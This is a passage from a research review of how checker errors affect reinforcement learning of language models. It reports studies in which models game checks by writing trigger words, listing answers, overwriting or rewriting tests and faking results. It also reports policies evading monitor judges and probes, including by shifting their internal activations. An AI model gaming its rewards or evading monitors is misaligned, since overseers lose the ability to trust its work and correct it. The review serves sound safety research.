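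Gupta and Joshi report the results of Cai and colleagues, who injected false negatives that depended on the answer's format and found that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that the rules had rejected.

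El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them during training, which gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. In a simulation with known error rates, Llama-3.2-1B trained with the correction did better than the same model trained on clean rewards. Removing bias can't explain this difference, because the clean rewards were already unbiased.

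The second opinion can also correct rewards directly. In *TinyV* (2025), a small model rechecks every answer that the rules reject. An audit of 226,000 answers rejected this way had found that 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the reference answer in language, formatting or notation. According to Gupta and Joshi, the recheck added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. It can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it may add false positives, and its FPR is unknown.

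### Wrong labels that repeat the model's mistakes

Both corrections fail when the reference answer is wrong in a way that matches the model's own errors. Suppose the reference answer to the pencil question is 134 instead of 34. Trace 2, which added where it should have subtracted, then gets 1 and the other three traces get 0. The checker rejects both correct answers and accepts one of the two wrong ones, so the FNR is 1, the FPR is 0.5 and J is −0.5.

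A dataset can contain many such questions and still have a positive average J. A correction based on that average applies the same shift and positive scaling to every question, so it can't reverse the update on the mislabelled ones. To reverse it, the trainer would have to know which questions are mislabelled.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this kind of error with an existing dataset that used Qwen2.5-Math-7B's wrong answers as the reference answers. They checked those answers using GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a second language model and manual review, and removed the 16.4% of the data where the supposedly wrong answers were correct. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems.

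Training on only wrong labels lowered scores by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC compared with clean labels, and did no better than rewarding any boxed answer. The average drop grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. When half the labels were wrong, none of five modified algorithms, including the forward correction, did noticeably better than plain GRPO. The best scored more than 3 points lower than training on clean data did. Gupta and Joshi add that the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

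Zhu and Kang also took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 whose reference queries were wrong. Across five models, training on the original labels gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. Repairing the labels is the only remedy known to work for errors like these.

Zhu and Kang dispute the claim by Lv and colleagues that this kind of training is robust to reward errors, but the measured losses are similar. Inverting the rewards on 40% of questions lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points, and making half the labels wrong lowered it by a little over 3. The experiments used different models and algorithms, so the comparison is rough. Part of the disagreement is about whether training that loses this much still counts as robust.

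### Training on leaky test suites

A weak test suite makes another kind of persistent error, because it accepts the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of this error on training, having registered the main predictions and analyses in advance.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One group of runs earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per task. The other group earned them by passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps. Zhang then scored both groups on 292 tasks that neither had trained on, using the larger kind of test suite.

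Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but accuracy on the new tasks was 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval for the loss from −0.42 to 0.74. The whole interval is below 1.5 points, the preregistered limit for calling the harm small. But both groups gained only 2 to 3 points on new MBPP tasks, so a loss near 0.74 points would still be a noticeable part of that gain.

Much of the extra reward went to incorrect programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and found that 47.6% were wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the rest failed because of faults in the larger set, such as invalid inputs. Counting every failure on the larger set as a false positive would therefore roughly double the estimated number of false positives.

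The policy did not seem to learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests was about 15% both early in training and at the end. On 9 of 11 tasks with persistent errors, the untrained models' passing programs already produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. GRPO also gives a correct program and a wrong one the same advantage when both pass, so it does not reinforce the wrong one more strongly.

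Two other small models showed a similar pattern. These results may not hold for larger models or longer training, where a policy has more chance to find and repeat mistakes that earn reward.

### Finding checker errors before training

Zhang's study also shows that developers can predict on which tasks a test suite will accept wrong programs. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model and recorded how many of those that passed the original tests failed the larger set. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of wrongly rewarded programs during training. On the tasks this audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the others.

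Fuzzing looks for failures by generating difficult inputs automatically. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to checkers:

1. Start with tasks whose correct outputs are known.
2. Alter outputs in ways that often confuse checkers, such as contradictory final answers or duplicate fields.
3. Run each altered output through the checker and a stricter version of it.
4. Inspect the cases that the checker accepts and the strict version rejects.
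5. Add a check that removes the error, and repeat with new alterations.

Ray planted bugs in three simple checkers. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of wrong outputs in mathematics, 87% in calls to software tools and 56% in programming. The strict versions accepted none of the same outputs. These rates depend on the bugs and test cases that Ray chose, so they don't estimate how often real checkers fail.

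Requiring a marker for the final answer cut the mathematics checker's FPR from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance cut it to zero. A test for contradictory answers made no difference. The programming checker had accepted printed text as the program's result. Correcting this cut its FPR from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

Ray also tried existing tools. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, all of which mentioned the right value without properly presenting it as the final answer. Whether accepting them is an error depends on the format the developer requires. Another tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. A low false positive rate is meaningful only if the checker can also parse the outputs and accept correct ones.

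### Learning only from rejections

When a checker's rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not, a trainer can use only the rejected traces. Xu and colleagues do this with negative-only policy optimization (NOPO), which lowers the probability of rejected traces and never directly raises the probability of accepted ones.

For a rejected trace, let Δ be the log of its probability under the current policy minus the log of its probability under a fixed reference model. The loss is

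(2/β) log(1 + exp(βΔ)),

where β is a positive constant. Its slope with respect to the trace's log-probability is 1 when Δ is zero and approaches zero as the trace becomes much less likely than it was under the reference model. This prevents training from pushing old failures down forever.

NOPO then multiplies the loss by the share of accepted traces in the group. If two of eight traces pass, each of the six failures gets a weight of 0.25. If none passes, the group has no effect, because nothing indicates where the probability should go instead. When Δ is zero, the update equals the negative half of a GRPO update without the division by the standard deviation. The number of accepted traces still affects training, so a checker that accepts too many also changes the weights on the failures.

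Xu and colleagues trained models on programming, logic and mathematics tasks with imperfect checkers and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9% | 48.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9% | 48.3% | 52.1% |

NOPO beat GRPO in nine of the ten comparisons. But measuring success within 16 attempts favours methods that keep a model's outputs varied, and reinforcing correct answers reduces variety even when the checker is perfect. The gain therefore isn't clear evidence that false positives caused GRPO's lower scores.

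### Random rewards that improved Qwen models

A reward decided by a coin flip has J = 0, so training on it should not improve the model. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, such rewards raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

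The result did not hold for most other models or on newer questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch can change the policy. If a token's probability can rise by at most 20% per batch, it can go from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write, even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which helps it on these problems, so doing so more often could raise its score.

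Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Contamination explains why the benefit was largest on old questions, but it doesn't explain how random rewards bring out the memorised answers.

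*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) challenges both accounts. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper finds by analysis that clipping has too small an effect to provide a learning signal, and in its experiments random rewards improved some models outside the Qwen family. It attributes the differences to how strong the model already is. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, which may explain some of the conflict.

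*Spurious Rewards* also reported large gains from training on wrong labels. These gains have a simpler explanation, because Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels in its dataset were correct. Without those, training on wrong labels did no better than rewarding the answer's format. Zhu and Kang also tried random numbers as reference answers, and the model's score fell by 6.7 to 27.8 points. That doesn't refute the coin-flip result, because a trace earned a reward only if its answer matched the random number.

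The dispute affects how much other results can prove. If random rewards can add 21 points on MATH-500, a similar gain by a Qwen2.5-Math model does not show that it learned from a checker's labels, unless the study also includes a random-reward baseline or newer questions. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

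## Reward hacking under automatic checking

A checker that wrongly accepts one answer in a thousand at random gives the policy nothing to exploit, because no way of writing an answer makes a mistake more likely. But if a checker accepts every output containing a certain phrase, the policy earns a reward whenever it happens to write that phrase. The update then makes the phrase more likely, so the checker makes the same mistake more often. Reward hacking can start this way without any plan to cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of programming agents, notes that training reinforces such behaviour just as it would reinforce a real solution.

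The initial error rate predicts little. Suppose a policy writes the phrase in 0.1% of its traces, always with a wrong answer, and solves 20% of questions in the rest. As in the careful-or-guess example, each round of exact imitation multiplies the odds of one method by the ratio of the two pass rates. The pass rate is 1 with the phrase and 0.2 without it, so each round multiplies the odds of the phrase by 5.

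| Rounds of imitation | Traces with the phrase | Checker's FPR | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 3% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 12% |
| 6 | 94% | 95% | 1.2% |

J starts at 0.999, which would imply almost perfect training if the errors were random. The calculation assumes that the honest pass rate stays at 20%. If the policy also gets better at solving the questions, the phrase gives it less of an advantage, so the outcome depends on whether the policy first learns to solve the questions or to use the phrase.

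### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and repeatable errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a perfect checker is easy to write, and added one kind of error to the checker at a time. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on 500 new sums after up to 500 training steps.

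| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
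| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe random errors as delaying learning, although random rejections still left OLMo 13.5 points behind when training ended. The repeatable false positives were far more harmful. With the 10% tolerance, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every trace then earned the reward, which left little signal for further improvement, and accuracy stayed flat.

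The two keywords led to different results because the models learned a style along with each word. When the keyword was "Certainly", they opened with it and then reasoned mostly correctly, but when it was "python", they wrote code followed by a made-up result.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, computed with a perfect checker, of the traces that contain the trigger. The conditional advantage is positive if those traces are right more often than other traces for the same question. They then trained OLMo separately on each of about 60 three-word triggers. Four of these triggers illustrate the pattern.

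| Trigger | Share of traces before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Triggers that appeared with correct answers led to a plateau. Among triggers that appeared with wrong answers, common ones led to collapse and rare ones faded. Egashira and colleagues say the rare ones faded because the true reward didn't support them. That can't be the whole explanation, because traces with a trigger that is always rewarded still score above average. Sound traces without the trigger may have started out much more common and come to pass the check almost as reliably.

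The outcome also depended on how often the trigger earned a reward. When "python" was rewarded 80% of the time, training was slow but did not end in complete collapse, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the word. This fits the odds calculation, since a trigger that is rewarded half the time does worse than answering honestly once honest answers pass more than half the time.

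The initial FPR was a poor guide to how training turned out. In one test, the researchers narrowed the tolerance so that the checker accepted near misses only on one side of the true value. The checker then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo. A high initial error rate could also be fairly harmless. A checker that rejected every answer in English had an FNR close to 1, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

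Using a perfect checker in a tenth of the steps made most plateaus temporary, but preventing collapse required using it in half of them. Even then, the policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a loophole created by an ordinary design choice. In their task, a model receives descriptions of several trains, including the colours and other features of their cars, and is told whether each train is eastbound or westbound. The model must find a logical rule that explains these labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

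The usual checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the question and tests whether it gives the correct labels. It does not compare the rule with a reference, because a correct rule can take many equivalent forms. A model can therefore pass by writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound, and so on. This list reproduces every label but cannot be used to label a new train.

The researchers detected such lists by giving every train and car a new name, leaving the colours and other properties unchanged, and running the model's original output through the checker again. A rule about red cars still passes after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They counted an output as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

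Each model answered 1,000 tasks, in four levels of difficulty. The accuracy figures count only outputs that passed after the renaming.

| Model | Accuracy on the hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts in all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
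| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

More than nine in ten shortcuts occurred on the two harder levels. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, because no other model they tested took a shortcut. The evidence is suggestive at best. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and the two OLMo-3 models took no shortcuts despite being trained with RLVR. About half of the Ministral models' outputs were not valid logic, which left them fewer chances to pass by any method. GPT-5 nano alone took almost three quarters of all the shortcuts.

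Some outputs looked like rules but were still lists, naming individual cars instead of trains. The researchers suggest that training may push models to conceal the shortcut. The renaming test cannot establish this because it is applied only to the output, not to how the model arrived at it.

Their training experiment is better evidence of cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renaming checker, and kept everything else the same. With the ordinary checker, the ordinary score and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

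The stronger checker closes this loophole, but not all of them. An output that fully describes each eastbound train without using names would still pass after the renaming, even though it doesn't explain what makes a train eastbound.

### Penalising hacks during training

In programming, a policy can sometimes interfere with the tests that check its answers. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. The setup had a deliberate flaw that let a submitted program replace the function that runs the tests. They repeated each experiment ten times and counted a run as hacked if exploits outnumbered correct programs or if correct programs almost disappeared. Without any countermeasure, all ten runs were hacked.

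The obvious countermeasure is a monitor that flags suspected hacks and reduces their reward. An earlier project in this line, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, reported that its best interventions matched training without the loophole, with no significant rise in hacking. In newer experiments, Wong and colleagues tried a language-model judge and a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, but most runs still hacked. The policy ended up only slightly better at programming than before training when monitored by the judge, and slightly worse when monitored by the probe.

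The monitors' accuracy before training did not explain the failure. The researchers also built artificial monitors by flipping the true labels at random, and those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. The policy could learn which hacks a real monitor tended to miss, but it could not do the same with an artificial monitor because the errors were random.

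The rewards show how accurate a random monitor has to be. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and a flag costs 3. If the monitor is wrong at rate e and honest attempts succeed at rate s, the average rewards are

hacking: 0.5 + 3e

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3e.

With e = 0.1 and s = 0.35, hacking earns a reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.25. Honest attempts earn more only when e is less than half of s, so a monitor that makes honesty the better strategy on easy problems can fail to do so on hard ones.

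Wong and colleagues observed two kinds of evasion against real monitors. The policy first drifted towards hacks that the monitor already tended to miss. In the runs with a probe, the policy's internal activations later shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Evasion learned against one judge also worked on others. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges not used in training.

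| Change to the training | Effect on hacking | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| More capable judge (GLM 5.1 instead of Qwen3 235B) | Less hacking; final accuracy of 19.4% instead of 12.7% | Similar accuracy before training, so a static test would not have picked it out |
| Probe trained on hacks from earlier runs | None when repeating those runs; suppressed in new ones | Needs hacked runs first; activations still shifted in new runs |
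| Dropping traces flagged by a probe, without a penalty | Activations did not shift, but some runs still hacked | No benefit when a judge did the flagging |
| Double-weight penalty in proportion to the monitor's score | More suppression | 40% of runs ended up writing almost only wrong programs |
| Easier problems | 60% of unmonitored runs hacked instead of 100% | Requires a supply of easier problems |

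The easier problems raised the policy's starting accuracy from 20% to 49%. In the odds calculation, a hack that always succeeds then grows by a factor of about 2 per round instead of 5. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

Wong and colleagues combined several of these changes in two other tasks. In medical chat, where the flawed reward favoured agreeing with the patient, an improved judge reduced hacking by 23 percentage points, to the level of training without the flaw, and did not lower accuracy. In writing biographies, where the flawed reward favoured adding invented facts, an improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but an improved probe reduced it by only 9.

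Another approach uses the policy's internal representations. Gupta and Joshi cite *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), in which Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini in an environment where it could overwrite its evaluator. The model hacked 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of LeetCode problems. Wu and Tang then reduced the advantage of traces whose activations resembled known shortcuts, which cut hacking to 24.9% and raised accuracy to 12.0%.

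### Judges and process reward models as rewards

The train and LeetCode experiments show that a policy can exploit even a deterministic checker. The checker's loopholes are specific, so a developer who finds one can usually close it with another rule. This is harder with a judge that reads free text, because a policy has endless ways to vary the text until the judge makes a mistake.

Gupta and Joshi collected results that include several severe cases. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a vulnerable judge until 94% of the policy's outputs were a stock introductory phrase. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), Li, Wu and Liu trained ten policies on MATH with a judge that answered yes or no. Five collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers, and this behavior became fixed within about 170 steps. Retraining the judge on the kinds of text that had fooled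 it prevented all eight collapses across two datasets, but a new search still found text that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Reward hacking also depends on the type of judge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* compared a fine-tuned judge that writes out its verdict with one that only outputs a score. The policy learned to exploit the judge that writes out its verdict, and that judge's rewards diverged from true accuracy near step 450. The policy did not learn to exploit the score-only judge or answer-matching rules.

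Process reward models are vulnerable when they replace the answer check. In *VeriGate*, Gupta and Joshi report that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K when such a model supplied the whole reward. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari and colleagues found that rephrasing a policy's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained from a process reward model. Much of the gain therefore came from wording, which is easier to change than the quality of a proof.

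A checker that combines exact matching with a judge can inherit the judge's weakness. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of assistant tasks in a simulated smartphone. Its checker compares each action that changes something with a reference action. It requires exact matches for fixed details, such as which email to answer, and uses a judge to decide whether free text is equivalent.

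In a test on 450 hand-labelled sets of actions, 99% of the sets the mixed checker accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a judge working alone. The sets came from models that had not trained against the checker, so these results give little evidence of how accurate the checker would be during training.

When Froger and colleagues used an early version of their automatic checker as a reward, the policy learned to exploit it on search tasks. Only the final message to the user counts in these tasks, so the reward depended almost entirely on the judge. The policy filled the message with increasingly complex code that contained no useful answer but led the judge to accept it. The team then had the judge also check the style of the message on every task, and reported no further hacking in follow-up experiments.

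### Reports from production training

Developers of large models report similar problems in their own training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the model tended to hack its reward in early experiments. On software repairs, the agent repeatedly found the published fix and copied it instead of working from the bug report, a failure known as solution leakage. The developers added training examples based on these cases before reinforcement learning began. They also searched their tasks for exploits and found many that had not appeared in training and that their existing clean-up procedures had missed.

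*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several layers of defence for the same kind of task. The developers remove traces of the later fix from each project and test the submitted code in a separate environment that the agent could not have altered. A judge then inspects the submissions that pass, and those it classifies as hacks receive no reward. Using the judge only on submissions that have passed limits the harm if it is fooled, because code that fails the tests still receives no reward.

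Neither report gives a hacking rate before and after these measures, so the measures' effect is hard to estimate. In a September 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, and said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. Wong and colleagues list other cases from leading developers, including models that used test data to cheat on machine-learning tasks.

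Reward hacking may affect a model's behavior beyond the hacked task. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to hack the company's production coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated settings. Anthropic had primed those models to hack, as Wong and colleagues point out, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary training run would have the same result.

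### Models that hardly learn to hack

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to produce reward hacking. The researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker, and included hints from which a model could work out each exploit. They tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward, and many of the supposed hacks were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that weak tests had missed.

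The researchers then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, the rates were about 25% for GPT-OSS and under 5% for Qwen. The two models were about equally able to find exploits but differed in their tendency to use them without being told to.

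A difference between model families cannot explain everything, because the model that hacked in all ten of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs was also a Qwen 3 model. The variety of loopholes probably matters more. In the LeetCode experiment, the same trick worked on every problem, so each success made the next more likely. EleutherAI rewarded 26 kinds of exploit, and learning one may not have helped much with the others.

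Models do not always learn to exploit a loophole. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only two of eight models learned to overwrite their tests when their earlier training had contained no hacking. An instruction-tuned Qwen model in the arithmetic experiments never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect on it. Zhang's policies also mostly did not exploit the weak programming tests.

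A model that has taken no shortcuts can start taking them with more training. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies began to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. OLMo-3 32B took no shortcuts on the train tasks, but OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13.

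## Unwanted behaviour that survives correctness filtering

A filter on final answers can remove a behaviour only to the extent that the behaviour changes those answers. A trace for the pencil question can be rude, or full of plans to cheat, and still end in 34. By the covariance formula for selection, a habit unrelated to correctness is as common after filtering as before. Even a habit that lowers accuracy can survive. If 30% of traces have a habit that halves their chance of being correct, it will still appear in 0.15/(0.15 + 0.7), or about 18%, of the traces that pass.

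Unwanted behaviour can survive even a perfect correctness check, so the problem is separate from false positives and from policies that learn to exploit a checker during reinforcement learning. Its survival does not establish whether a model trained on the remaining traces learns the behaviour, or whether the behaviour then affects the model's answers.

### Honest solutions written under a prompt to cheat

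Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to make a model hack by training it only on honest solutions. They gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the faulty case as a special exception, which counted as a hack. They built the training set in three steps:

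1. Sample ten solutions per problem, with a system prompt telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the wrong ones. With this prompt, 28% of its solutions were hacks.
2. Use a language-model judge to find the hacks, and keep only honest solutions.
3. Fine-tune the model on those solutions, with the system prompt removed.

The final set had only 146 examples. The researchers also inspected it by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed.

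After training, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. Hacking also rose in a multiple-choice version of the task. In a control run, the researchers used the same solutions but left the system prompt in place, and hacking fell.

The reasoning that came with the honest solutions was often suspect. Half of the traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. One task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to get round the faulty test, then wrote the correct program. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training reinforced this kind of reasoning along with the honest code.

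A small calculation shows how that could raise the hacking rate. Suppose that, under the system prompt, 51% of traces set out to pass the tests, 55% of those end in a hack, and no other traces do. The hacking rate is then 28%, and 32% of the honest traces (0.23/0.72) set out to pass the tests, which both match the measurements.

A model that imitated the honest traces exactly would never hack. But if it learns only which approach to choose, as in the careful-or-guess example, it will hack in 0.32 × 0.55, or about 18%, of its traces. This is down from 28% with the system prompt, but without the prompt it is an increase for any model that previously hacked less than 18% of the time.

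Results from other models fit this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest traces without the system prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. In every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it. Russo's guarantee that imitating successes cannot lower the success rate does not apply here, because it covers a policy trained on its own traces, and these traces came from a policy with a system prompt that the trained policy lacked.

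Readers of the post suggested another explanation, which is that the filter changes the mix of problems. On some problems hacking hardly makes sense, so the closest a trace can come to it is talking about the tests. If the filter removes the problems where hacking is natural, the remaining examples may push the model towards hacking on balance. This probably explains only part of the effect, because the researchers drew ten solutions per problem. Even if the model hacks on a problem 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten solutions is honest.

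Training on the programs without the reasoning would test more directly whether the reasoning is the cause, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. But developers often remove or change a prompt between sampling and training, as with the hints in *STaR*.

Changing the prompt in the opposite direction can reduce hacking. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) sampled outputs with prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained on them with more permissive prompts. This reduced several kinds of cheating, even though cheating still earned more reward. In their test of gameable scoring rules, using the same prompt for both stages increased cheating, even when that prompt discouraged it. Changing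 prompts between stages also made some models slightly worse at following instructions.

### A few hacks in distilled data

A more ordinary failure is a filter that accepts a few hacks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything. A separate exact check, not used in training, shows whether the model solved the original puzzle.

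The researchers collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the editable test. About 1.2% of these were hacks. o4-mini sometimes cheated without being asked to when it could not find a solution.

Those few examples had a large effect on some models during later reinforcement learning. With GRPO alone, only two of eight models had learned to hack. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six on o4-mini's solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked more than 96% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

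The examples also seem to have taught a particular way to hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to hack without examples changed the target. Some of the behaviour carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitor classed as hacks rose from 3% to 38%. Most of these hacks consisted of writing the expected outputs into the program, a method that training on the puzzle had not taught.

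The researchers fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples and varied the share of hacks. Larger shares generally led to earlier hacking. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at roughly 50% when 10% or 20% were. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached about 80% with any of the three shares.

Khalifa and colleagues solved this problem with a better filter. They used the exact check to remove every hack before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then ran the same reinforcement learning with the loophole still open. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. Penalising hacks during reinforcement learning also preserved performance, but a strict instruction not to modify the tests reduced the share of solved puzzles to zero.

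The filter probably worked because only the traces it removed contained the unwanted behaviour. o4-mini wrote the remaining traces without encouragement to cheat, and the student had not learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. In the perfect-labels experiment, by contrast, every trace came from a model told to pass the tests at any cost.

If a developer cannot identify the hacks, a learned reward may help. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same puzzle with a set of demonstrations, 10% of which are hacks. It combines the test with a learned reward for resembling the demonstrations. The resulting policy hacked very little and solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained on the exact check. The method depends on most of the demonstrations being honest.

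### Removing the harmful steps

A developer can cut the harmful parts out of a trace instead of discarding the whole trace. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested this on records of an AI agent using software tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records, some of which included harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process, and then removed those actions. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the records and measured how often the model leaked confidential information in a simulated workplace.

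| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, an existing public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |
| Records written as harmless by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Records written as harmless by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful records with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful records, unedited | 24.9% |

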